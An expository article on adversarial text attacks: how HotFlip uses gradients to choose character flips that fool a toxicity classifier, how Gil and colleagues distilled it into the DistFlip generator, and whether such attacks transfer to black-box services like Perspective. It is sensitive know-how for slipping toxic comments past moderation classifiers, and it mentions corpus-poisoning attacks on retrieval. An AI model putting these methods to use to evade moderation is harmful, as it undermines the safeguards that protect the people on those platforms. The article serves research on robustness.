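# Distilling white-box adversarial attacks into a fast generator, and whether the result transfers to black-box systems

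## Adversarial examples, access to a model, and what it means to distil an attack

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake about it. Many of the strongest attacks use the model's parameters to search for the most damaging change, and they repeat the search for every new input. Researchers have tried to avoid repeating this search by training a second neural network to output the change directly. They have also asked whether such a network works against systems whose owners keep the parameters secret. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DistFlip to imitate HotFlip, an attack that misspells words, and then tried it on Perspective, Google's service for scoring how toxic a comment is.

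### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Most neural classifiers compute a probability for every label and output the most probable one. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. One item reports that the South African township of Soweto is marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier correctly labelled it World, with a probability of 57%. The attack then changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier switched to Science/Technology with a probability of 95%. Replacing one character with another is called a flip.

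The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

J(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x; θ)

Here x is the input, y is the correct label, and θ is the set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the Soweto item, the loss is −ln 0.57, or about 0.56. After the flip, World has at most the remaining 5% of the probability, so the loss is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

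Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, takes the gradient with respect to x instead, and moves the input in a direction that raises the loss. The same algorithm, backpropagation, computes both gradients. For a small change η to the input, the gradient gives a linear estimate of the new loss:

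J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this estimate to build a one-step attack on images called the fast gradient sign method. It sets η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), which shifts every pixel up or down by ε, in the direction that raises the estimated loss. They explain that small shifts are enough because their effects add up. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, the shifts add εmn to its output, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.25 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

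Text must be converted to numbers before these methods can be applied. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the alphabet with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. Flipping "mood" to "mooP" moves the 1 in the last character's list from the position for d to the position for P. The gradient has an entry for every position in every list, so computing it once estimates the effect of every possible flip in the text.

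### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered slightly to make a classifier err. For an image x, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. An adversarial example therefore has to make the model err while a person still sees or reads the input as before. Random noise does poorly on both counts. When they added heavy random noise to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The attacked networks classified none of the adversarial versions correctly, although the changes to those images were far smaller.

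In text, the second condition has to be about meaning, since any reader can see the P in "mooP". Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a flip only if the resulting string was not a word in the vocabulary, which lowers the risk of turning one real word into another. They also asked crowd workers to classify the news items, and median accuracy was slightly lower on manipulated items (85.71%) than on clean ones (87.49%). Swapping whole words is more likely to change the meaning. If someone changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, a sentiment classifier ought to change its answer, so the altered review is not an adversarial example.

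*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "adversarial example" more loosely, for any input that an adversary has modified to cause an error, even if the model still answers correctly. Under the stricter definition, an input that the model still classifies correctly is a failed attempt and lowers the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which an attack works. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing which errors count as success and how many tries the attack gets, because it is easier to cause any wrong label than a particular one, and easier to succeed in fifty tries than in one.

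### Levels of access

How an attacker would find the P in "mooP" depends on how much access the classifier's owner gives outsiders. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish three situations. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, which means they know its architecture and all its parameters and can compute the gradient directly.

An attacker who can only send queries submits a text and receives an answer. If the answer includes probabilities, the attacker can try different letters and keep those that lower the 57% for World. If the answer is only a label, most trials will return "World" again, and the attacker can't tell whether the last letter moved the text closer to the boundary. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls attacks that use probabilities score-based and attacks that use only labels decision-based, and notes that a cap on the number of queries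 restricts both.

An attacker who has no contact with a model before the final attempt has to compute the attack on another model and submit the finished text. The model that supplies the gradients is the source model, and the model the attacker wants to fool is the target model. An attack transfers if it is computed on the source and succeeds on a different target. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. An attacker can improve the odds by training the source model on the target's training data or on other data from the same distribution.

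Papers name these situations differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call everything short of full access black-box. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) assumes a black-box attacker who cannot query the target. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) also reserves "black-box" for attacks without queries and calls query-based attacks "gray-box". The broad usage, in which a black-box system is any system whose parameters are hidden, is more convenient for comparing cases, but an account of an attack should then state how many queries the attacker made and what the system returned.

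A generator, a network that outputs attacks directly, does not fit neatly into any of these levels because the access it requires changes. Training it requires white-box access to a model, but afterwards it can attack new inputs without any contact with that model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, call this setting "semi-whitebox". The label applies only when the generator attacks the model it was trained against. Against a different model, success also depends on whether the attacks transfer.

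### Two meanings of distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used "distillation" to mean transferring the knowledge in a large model to a small one that is easier to deploy. Researchers who study attacks have borrowed the word for two rather different operations.

One form of distillation copies the target model. Xiao and colleagues feed images to a black-box classifier b, collect its outputs, and train their own network f to match them by minimising the average cross-entropy between f(x) and b(x). The attacker has the parameters of this copy, often called a substitute, and can use them for white-box attacks. In a "dynamic" version, Xiao and colleagues keep querying the target with newly generated adversarial images and retrain the copy on the target's outputs. Without these queries, the attacker would not know how well the copy matches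 the target on altered images, where the match matters most.

The second operation is copying the attack. Gil and colleagues ran HotFlip on many comments against a source model of their own, recorded the flips, and trained a network to predict the next flip from the text alone. The slow search that supplies the training data is the teacher attack, and the trained network, which takes in a text and outputs a change, is the generator. "Attack distillation" refers only to this second operation.

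Copying a target requires queries, possibly a great many, and the target's owner may notice them. Attack distillation requires computing time and a source model that the attacker fully controls, but it can be done without querying the target. An attacker can also combine the two by copying the target, running a teacher attack on the copy and training a generator on the results.

### Imitating the teacher or training against the loss

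Attack distillation is a form of amortised optimisation. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes methods that train a model to predict the solutions of many similar optimisation problems, so that the computation needed to solve them is spread over all later uses. In one example from outside this field, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

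Amos sorts the training methods into two groups, and both apply to generators. Write g(x) for the change that the generator outputs and a(x) for the change that the teacher attack found. Imitation minimises the average distance between the two:

average over x of D(g(x), a(x))

Training against the loss dispenses with the teacher. It adjusts the generator so that its outputs raise the source model's loss J, with a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps the changes small:

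average over x of [ −J(θ, x + g(x), y) + λ · size(g(x)) ]

Once the teacher's results are stored, training by imitation needs no further access to the source model, and each result comes from a full search. Amos considers this approach best suited to distilling known solutions into a faster model. Its weakness appears when an input has several good solutions. Suppose that a B at the end of "mood" would have fooled the news classifier just as well as the P did. If the teacher recorded the P, a generator that proposes the B is penalised as much as one that proposes a letter that wouldn't fool the classifier. With images the problem can be worse, because a generator that minimises squared distance to two opposite changes will output their average, which may be no change at all. The generator also gets no signal when it finds a better flip than the teacher's.

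Training against the loss avoids these problems, since any change that raises the loss counts as progress. However, it can get stuck in local optima, and it usually requires a gradient from the source model's loss back through the generator's output to the generator's parameters. This works for images because a small change in the parameters produces a small change in the pixels, which in turn produces a small change in the loss.

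For text, the chain breaks at the last step, where the generator computes a score for every character and outputs the one with the highest score. If a small adjustment raises the score of P from 2.1 to 2.2 when P already has the highest score, the output is still "mooP" and the loss does not change. So the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters is zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at the points where one letter overtakes another. One way around this is to feed the source model a blend, say 70% P and 30% d. The blend is a valid list of numbers, but nobody could type it, and the effect may vanish when it is rounded to a real letter. Amos also points to reinforcement learning, which can use the loss as a score without differentiating it.

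HotFlip avoids this obstacle because it uses gradients only to rank a finite list of text flips, and it has no generator whose parameters must be updated through the choice of flip. Imitation avoids it too, because predicting the teacher's flip amounts to two ordinary classification problems, which position to change and which character to put there. Gil and colleagues trained DistFlip on the sum of the two losses.

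### New inputs and new models

A generator can succeed or fail in two independent respects. It generalises across inputs if it succeeds on inputs absent from its training data while the model under attack stays the same. It transfers if it succeeds against a different model from the one it was trained to attack. The inputs can be seen or unseen and the model can be the same or different, which gives four possible tests.

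| | Tried on the source model | Tried on the target model |
|---|---|---|
| **Input seen in the generator's training** | Fit: has the generator learned the attacks it trained on? | Transfer alone |
| **New input** | Generalisation across inputs alone | Generalisation and transfer together |

An attack's success on the model it was built against is weak evidence that it will work on a different model. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images using ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, as the source model. An attack that takes ten small gradient-sign steps succeeded on 99.6% of the images against ResNet-50 but only 7.5% against a vision transformer, a classifier of a different design. The cruder one-step version succeeded less often on ResNet-50 (49.2%) but more often on the transformer (11.9%). Both attacks run a new search for each image, so the drop in success between the two models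 comes entirely from the change of model.

The bottom right-hand cell is still attainable, though. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that cause errors when added to almost any image, including images not used to compute the pattern. One such pattern, computed on the network VGG-19, had a fooling ratio above 53% on every other architecture tested.

Gil and colleagues' experiments belong in the bottom row. They tested DistFlip against their own source model on unseen comments, then against Perspective on comments from the validation set. A low score in the second test could mean either that DistFlip imitated HotFlip badly or that HotFlip's own flips don't work on Perspective. Running HotFlip, the teacher attack, on the same comments and submitting the results to Perspective would distinguish these explanations. If both attacks did equally badly, the loss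 would come from transfer, and better imitation would not recover it.

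## HotFlip, the white-box attack that was imitated

DistFlip was trained only on examples from HotFlip searches, so it would probably reproduce any systematic error in those searches. HotFlip uses a formula to estimate from one gradient how much each possible flip would raise the loss, and a search procedure to build a sequence of flips.

### Scoring a single flip

HotFlip attacks classifiers that receive each character as a one-hot vector. Their first layer converts the vector into an embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents the character. Software normally looks up the embedding as a row in a table, an operation that has no gradient. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that multiplying the one-hot vector by the whole table gives the same row and does have a gradient.

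Write x_i^b for the entry that stands for character b at position i. Replacing the current character a with b moves the 1 from x_i^a to x_i^b, so the flip is a vector v with −1 in one place, +1 in another and 0 everywhere else. When v takes the place of η in the linear estimate of the loss, only two terms survive:

J(x + v, y) − J(x, y) ≈ ∇ₓJ · v = ∂J/∂x_i^b − ∂J/∂x_i^a

HotFlip picks the position i and the new character b that make this difference largest. It needs one forward pass, which runs the model on the text to get the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A 100-character comment in the 96-character alphabet that Gil and colleagues used has 9,500 possible flips, so measuring the effect of each one directly would take 9,500 forward passes.

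Suppose a toxicity classifier gives the one-word comment "dumb" an 80% probability of being toxic, the correct label is "toxic", and the alphabet has only six letters. The table below shows an invented gradient, with the entries for the current letters in bold.

| New letter | Position 1 (now d) | Position 2 (now u) | Position 3 (now m) | Position 4 (now b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **−0.2** |
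| d | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| m | 0.4 | 0.3 | **−0.6** | 0.1 |
| n | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| u | 0.3 | **−0.4** | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| v | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The largest entry is the 1.0 for n in position 1, but putting an n there removes the d, so the estimated gain is only 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Changing u to v in position 2 gives 0.9 − (−0.4) = 1.3, and changing m to n in position 3 gives 0.5 − (−0.6) = 1.1. No other flip exceeds 1.0, so HotFlip outputs "dvmb".

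Ebrahimi and colleagues extended the formula to insertions and deletions. An inserted character pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so they treated an insertion as a series of flips and added up the estimates. They divided the sum by √(2N), the length of the vector for N flips, to make the operations comparable. Gil and colleagues left out insertions and deletions, so DistFlip learned only replacements.

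### Why the estimate can rank the wrong flip first

The classifier's loss on "dumb" is −ln 0.80, or 0.22. Suppose we now run the classifier on HotFlip's two top-ranked flips. The first, "dvmb", gets a 59% probability of being toxic, for a loss of 0.52. That is an increase of 0.30 instead of the estimated 1.3, and the comment is still classified as toxic. The second, "dunb", gets 24%, for a loss of 1.42. That is an increase of 1.20, and this flip would have changed the label.

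To see how this can happen, imagine gradually blending the u in "dumb" into a v, with t as the v's share of the blend. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at t = 0, where the text still reads "dumb". If the loss rises by 1.3t − t², its slope starts at 1.3, but the loss peaks at t = 0.65 and is only 0.3 above its starting value when the replacement is complete at t = 1. If changing m to n raises the loss by 1.1t + 0.1t², the slope starts lower, at 1.1, but the loss ends up 1.2 higher. An attack on an image can keep its changes small enough for the slope to remain a good guide, but a flip has to go all the way to t = 1. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to find tokens that language models handle badly, attributes errors in such estimates to this distance and restricts its search to nearby tokens.

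How often the ranking is wrong depends on the model and the alphabet. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the estimate on a model that translates German into English. They applied the best-scoring flip to every word of each test sentence, then compared the estimated rise in loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order. They considered this good enough for ranking changes, although the estimates varied less than the true values. The test compared whole sentences, so it doesn't measure how often the top-scoring flip was the best one available.

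Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured that directly in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, using word swaps in a retrieval model, which finds passages relevant to a search query. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. Cardoso and colleagues found similar noise when they searched for prompts that activate particular features inside a language model, where many swaps that helped had poor gradient scores. Both studies involved vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. Picking the best of 96 characters is easier, so HotFlip's hit rate on characters may well be higher, but the gradient estimate is clearly more useful for narrowing down the candidate swaps than for choosing the best one.

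### Beam search and HotFlip+

One flip is often not enough. The simplest way to find several is a greedy search, which applies the best-scoring flip, computes a new gradient on the altered text, and repeats. Every later step builds on the first flip, even if it was a poor choice, as with "dvmb".

Beam search keeps K texts at each step instead of one. With K = 2, the first step would keep both "dvmb" and "dunb". The second step computes a gradient for each, scores every possible next flip of both, and keeps the best two resulting texts. A search of r steps makes on the order of K · r forward passes and as many backward passes, or about 50 of each for K = 10 and r = 5. Measuring the loss of every candidate on a 100-character text would take about 480,000 forward passes.

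A wider beam helps only if the search ranks its texts accurately. The original version scores a sequence by adding up the estimates for its flips, so "dvmb" would enter the second step ahead of "dunb", 1.3 to 1.1, even though the true loss of "dvmb" is far lower. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead ranked sequences by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next flip. This worked better and added little computation, because the forward pass had already produced the true loss.

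HotFlip+, which Gil and colleagues devised to get better training data, checks candidate flips by running the source model on them. It keeps a beam of three texts and, at each step, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible flip. It discards any flipped text whose estimate doesn't exceed the lowest estimate in the new beam, and runs the model on the rest. Each remaining text replaces the most toxic text in the beam if the model scores it as less toxic. The search ends when the least toxic text scores below 0.5. On "dumb", a search that ran the model on both leading candidates would choose "dunb" and stop. HotFlip+ can still miss a good flip, because it never runs the model on candidates whose gradient estimates are too low.

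The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the same compromise in a different attack, which shortlists changes by gradient and then measures the loss of each. Later work on character changes stopped using the gradient. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that HotFlip's character gradients exist only for models that read single characters, whereas most language models now read tokens. The paper's attack, Charmer, first tries a space at each position to find where a change matters most, then runs the model on every possible character at those positions. Against a news classifier based on the language model BERT, it succeeded on 98.5% of items with an average of 3.7 character edits, and took 8.7 seconds per item.

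### The original test on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on the AG's News collection, which has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items. Their classifier builds a representation of each word from its characters and then reads the words in order. They attacked a tenth of the test items using a beam search of width 10. The attack could flip, insert or delete characters, but could change at most 10% of the characters in an item.

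The HotFlip paper also varied how confident the classifier had to be in its wrong answer for an attack to count as a success. Even at a required confidence of 0.9, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the items. At 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and an attacker without gradients who tried random character changes did much worse still. About 80% of HotFlip's changes were flips.

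These results come from one classifier on one dataset, but Ebrahimi and colleagues give a reason to expect other character-level models to be fragile too. A character-level model computes a representation for any string, so changing a single letter can move a word close to an unrelated one, whereas a word-level model treats every misspelling as the same unknown word. In their model, changing "local" to "loral" put "moral" and "coral" among its nearest words, and changing "talk" to "taln" put "tall" and "talent" among its nearest words.

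HotFlip was much less productive at swapping whole words in film reviews. To preserve the meaning, the attack replaced a word only with one that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and it left common function words alone. Under these rules it found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, which is 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

### Adversarial training

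Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a model's training data. The model's weak points shift as its parameters change, so the examples must be regenerated throughout training, which makes a slow attack impractical. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore used a faster version of HotFlip that computed one gradient per text and applied the best flips all at once, changing 20% of the characters. They then attacked the trained models on the whole test set, using the full beam search limited to flips.

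| Added during training | Error on clean items | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's examples gave the lowest error on clean text and the largest drop in the attack success rate. Noise in the embeddings helped less, perhaps because it doesn't correspond to any text an attacker could type. The attack still succeeded on more than two-thirds of the items. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test attack being stronger than the one used in training.

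The translation study is consistent with this explanation, since it used the same one-step attack in training and testing. On German, the attack cut an ordinary model's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations, from 0 to 100) from 31.81 to 5.50. An adversarially trained model scored 31.81 on clean text and 26.51 under attack. The protection was fairly specific to that attack, since the same model scored only 7.75 on text with heavy random noise. Adversarial training took about three times as long as usual.

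### The cost of starting again with every text

Gil and colleagues saw two drawbacks in HotFlip that a trained network might avoid. The first is that HotFlip doesn't use the results of earlier attacks. Even if changing "dumb" to "dunb" has fooled a classifier in a thousand comments, HotFlip still computes a new gradient and scores every flip the next time the word appears. The second is that finding better attacks requires a more thorough search, which takes longer.

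Their measurements on toxic comments show this trade-off. The table gives the average number of flips needed to change the source model's prediction. The times are calculated from the speeds that Gil and colleagues report for a single graphics card.

| Search | Flips, all comments | Flips, without the hardest 15% | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (K = 1) | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| Beam search, K = 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
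| Beam search, K = 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

The hardest 15% are mostly comments that repeat profanities, where the attack has to disguise one word after another. On the remaining 85%, greedy search needs hardly more flips than beam search. Greedy search has a high average number of flips overall because it needs roughly 80 on the hardest comments, against about 18 for a beam of five. Doubling the beam from five to ten doubles the time but reduces the number of flips very little. HotFlip+, which runs the model on the candidates, needs fewer flips than a beam of ten, even on the easier comments, but takes nearly three times as long.

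A few seconds per comment adds up over thousands of comments, and larger searches can take far longer. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, studied a word-level version that writes passages designed to appear in the results for many search queries. One 50-token passage took an average of four hours on a graphics card, with up to 5,000 steps and 100 candidates checked at each step. They cut this to 15 minutes by averaging the queries' embeddings and using the average as the target, instead of computing a gradient for every query. The search can therefore be made much faster without training a student to replace it, but even the faster version starts each new passage from random text and runs the whole search again.

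## DistFlip, the network trained to imitate HotFlip

DistFlip is trained on the results of many HotFlip searches, so it can attack a new comment without running a search. To build it, Gil and colleagues first needed a source model for HotFlip to attack.

### The source model

The source model was trained on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had classified each comment under six labels and released them for a public challenge on detecting rude and disrespectful language. Gil and colleagues used only the "toxic" label, which applies to 9.5% of the comments.

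The model reads a comment character by character with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a list of numbers, called its state, as it moves along the text. The GRU has two layers that read in both directions, so the state at each character reflects the text on either side. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer converts the average into a probability that the comment is toxic.

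Gil and colleagues report an AUC of 96.5%, comparable to the top entries in the challenge. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic comment than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Accuracy would be a poor measure for this dataset because a model that labeled every comment harmless would be 90.5% accurate.

### Turning searches into training pairs

Gil and colleagues ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set. They say they continued each search until the source model's probability of "toxic" fell below 0.15, under the 0.5 at which the predicted label changes. Each flip gave one training example, which paired the text just before the flip with the flip's position and new character.

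One comment in the paper reads "This article sucks woo woo woooooo", and a trained DistFlip changed "sucks" to "xuxks". If a HotFlip search had made the same two flips from left to right, it would have supplied these pairs:

| Text | Position | New character |
|---|---|---|
| This article sucks woo woo woooooo | 14 | x |
| This article xucks woo woo woooooo | 16 | x |

The second pair begins with a text that already contains a flip. DistFlip needs such examples because it will have to add flips to text it has already changed.

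Gil and colleagues built three datasets, each with a different search. Beam search with K = 5 (HotFlip-5) produced 64,000 pairs, K = 10 (HotFlip-10) produced 62,000, and HotFlip+ produced 46,000. The student models trained on them are called DistFlip-5, DistFlip-10 and DistFlip+.

Dividing the pair counts by 13,815 comments gives 4.6, 4.5 and 3.3 pairs per comment. On test comments, the three searches needed almost the same number of flips (4.6, 4.5 and 3.2) just to change the source model's prediction. Searches that continued until the probability fell below 0.15 should have needed more. Perhaps the flip that takes the probability below 0.5 usually takes it below 0.15 as well, or perhaps some of the searches stopped at 0.5, the limit in the paper's pseudo-code for HotFlip+.

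### The student network

DistFlip first replaces each character with a pretrained 300-dimensional embedding. A one-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, then processes the text in both directions and produces a 512-dimensional state for each character. Two small networks, called heads, take these states as input.

The position head has hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and computes one score per character of the text. A softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, one per position, that add up to 1. The character head has two hidden layers of 100 units. At each position, it computes a score for each of the 96 characters in the alphabet, and another softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

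If the teacher flipped position j to character c in text x, the loss for that pair is the sum of two cross-entropies:

L = −log p(j | x) − log p(c | x, j)

The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so L is the negative logarithm of the probability that DistFlip assigns to the teacher's whole flip. The second term uses the character head's output only at position j, so the pair gives that head no information about which character to put at any other position.

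As an invented example, suppose DistFlip receives the comment about the article, and its position head gives probabilities of 0.40 to the s at the start of "sucks", 0.35 to the c, and 0.25 to all other positions combined. The character head gives x a probability of 0.60 at the s and 0.80 at the c. If the teacher changed the s to x, the loss is −ln(0.40 × 0.60), or about 1.43. Training would adjust the parameters to raise the 0.40 and the 0.60.

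To attack a comment, DistFlip picks the most probable position and then the most probable character at that position. Here it replaces the s with x, giving "xucks", a flip with a joint probability of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The other flip is more probable, at 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28. Gil and colleagues chose the position first, but multiplying the two heads' outputs before choosing would select the more probable flip with almost no extra computation.

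The altered comment then becomes DistFlip's next input. DistFlip retains nothing from the previous step, so it must identify "xucks" as a partly disguised word from the text alone. If it now picks the c, the result is "xuxks".

DistFlip also has no output for "stop". In the experiments, the attack ended when the source model changed its prediction, so the attack had to run the source model after each flip. Amos calls a model "fully amortised" if it predicts solutions without using the original objective, and "semi-amortised" if it still uses it. DistFlip is fully amortised in choosing flips, but the complete attack still needs the source model to determine how many flips to make.

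### Flips needed to fool the source model

Gil and colleagues counted the flips each attack needed to change the source model's prediction on toxic test comments. They also tested two baselines that replace a character with a random one. The first picks the character to replace at random, and the second picks the one with the highest weight in the source model's attention layer. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that exactly 15% of comments fall in the difficult group, where most comments repeat profanities.

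| Attack | All comments | Without the hardest 15% | Hardest 15% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 12 |
| HotFlip-10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 18 |
| HotFlip-5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 18 |
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 23 |
| DistFlip-10 | 7.5 | 2.27 | 37 |
| DistFlip-5 | 8.6 | 2.30 | 44 |
| HotFlip-1 (greedy) | 13.8 | 2.24 | 79 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | 234 |
| Highest attention | 70.6 | 36.09 | 266 |

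On the easier 85% of comments, DistFlip+ needs fewer flips than either beam search, although it never computes a gradient. It doesn't beat HotFlip+, its teacher. The other two students need about 5% more flips than their teachers on these comments, roughly as many as greedy search.

The students fall much further behind on the hardest comments. DistFlip+ needs 13% more flips than HotFlip+ on the easier group but nearly twice as many on the difficult one, where DistFlip-5 needs about 2.4 times as many as HotFlip-5. All three students still do better than greedy search on the difficult group.

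The attention baseline did worse than random flips. Attention weights indicate which characters contribute most to the model's average, not where a change would lower the toxicity score. The baseline may also return to the same character several times if its weight stays high after a flip. Neither baseline uses information about which replacement would work, so beating them is a modest achievement. A lookup table of the flip HotFlip most often made in each profane word would be a harder comparison, but Gil and colleagues didn't try one.

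### Behavioural cloning and compounding errors

DistFlip is trained by what robotics researchers call behavioural cloning, in which a student learns, with supervision, from the situations a demonstrator encountered and the actions it took. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) gives the example of a small drone that learned to fly along a forest trail from images taken by cameras mounted on a hiker, labelled with the directions in which the hiker walked. For DistFlip, the demonstrator is HotFlip, the situation is the current text, and the action is the next flip.

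Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed a known weakness of this method in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. A student's actions determine what it sees next. If the drone drifts off the trail, its camera will show views the hiker's cameras rarely recorded, and it may steer even worse from there. Likewise, if DistFlip makes a flip that HotFlip would not have made, its next input will be unlike the texts in its training data.

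Suppose a student departs from its teacher with probability ε at each step, measured on texts from the teacher's own searches, and that an attack takes T flips. In the worst case, every flip after the first mistake is also a mistake. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected total is at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

This is within the εT² bound that Ross and Bagnell proved for any deterministic teacher. The total also can't exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT².

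With an error rate of 10% and a run of two flips, the worst-case sum is 0.3 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. With twelve flips, the sum is 7.8, compared with 1.2. HotFlip+ needs an average of 1.66 flips on the easier comments and about 12 on the hardest, so compounding has little room to do damage in most attacks and a lot of room in a minority. (The 10% is only an illustration. Gil and colleagues don't report how often DistFlip picks the same flip as its teacher.)

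The worst case also assumes that the student can never recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a milder bound for tasks in which the teacher could recover from any single mistake with at most u extra loss. The total extra loss is then at most uTε, which grows in proportion to T, although ε must be measured on the situations the student itself creates. Flipping letters seems to be such a task, because a useless flip leaves the rest of the comment as it was and HotFlip could carry on from there. The mistake will often add just one extra flip. But if DistFlip changes a letter and later changes it back, it will face the same text as before and repeat the same flips for ever.

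It also helps that flips are discrete choices. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that errors grow at most quadratically in discrete settings but can grow exponentially in continuous control. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that even the quadratic growth is avoidable when the teacher is deterministic, the student uses the same parameters at every step, and training minimises the logarithmic loss. DistFlip uses one network throughout, and its cross-entropies are logarithmic losses. However, the result also assumes that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly, and it isn't clear that a one-layer LSTM can reproduce every choice of a search guided by another network's gradients.

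HotFlip has access to the gradient, which DistFlip lacks. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) studied a comparable mismatch in simulated walking robots, where the teacher was given the robot's exact physical state and the student had only recent camera images. Copying the teacher worked about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when the robot's movements were predictable, but it became less competitive as the researchers added random noise to the motors. Editing text involves no such noise, because a given flip always produces the same new text. For a fixed source model, the text also fully determines the gradient, so DistFlip could infer the gradient from the text if it has enough capacity.

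DistFlip has less information about the search than HotFlip does. Beam search may keep a flip because it combined well with a later one, but the training pair records only the text and the flip. Two comments that pass through similar texts can therefore have different "correct" flips for reasons that the training data doesn't include.

The gap between students and teachers widens on difficult comments, which is consistent with compounding errors, but these comments may be harder to imitate for another reason. In a comment that repeats an insult thirty times, HotFlip could start with almost any copy. The student has to predict which one, and later it must find the copies that remain undisguised. Comparing the student's predictions on HotFlip's intermediate texts with those on its own intermediate texts would help separate the two explanations.

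Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, a standard remedy for compounding errors. It runs the student, labels each situation the student reached with what the teacher would have done there, adds these labels to the training data, and trains again. This is awkward when the teacher is a person, but HotFlip can label any text at any time. The drawback is computing time, because HotFlip+ takes about two seconds per flip, so collecting another 46,000 labels would take about as long as collecting the original ones. Gil and colleagues trained only on the teacher's own searches.

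### Why the costlier teacher had the better student

DistFlip+ learned from 46,000 pairs and beat two students that had over 60,000. All three datasets came from the same comments, but HotFlip+ produced fewer pairs because it finished sooner.

If the training comments resemble the test comments, the hardest 15% of comments produced more than half of the pairs in each dataset and about two-thirds of the difference in size between the HotFlip-10 and HotFlip+ datasets. Consecutive texts from a long search differ by only one character, so DistFlip-10 had many more training pairs but not much more variety.

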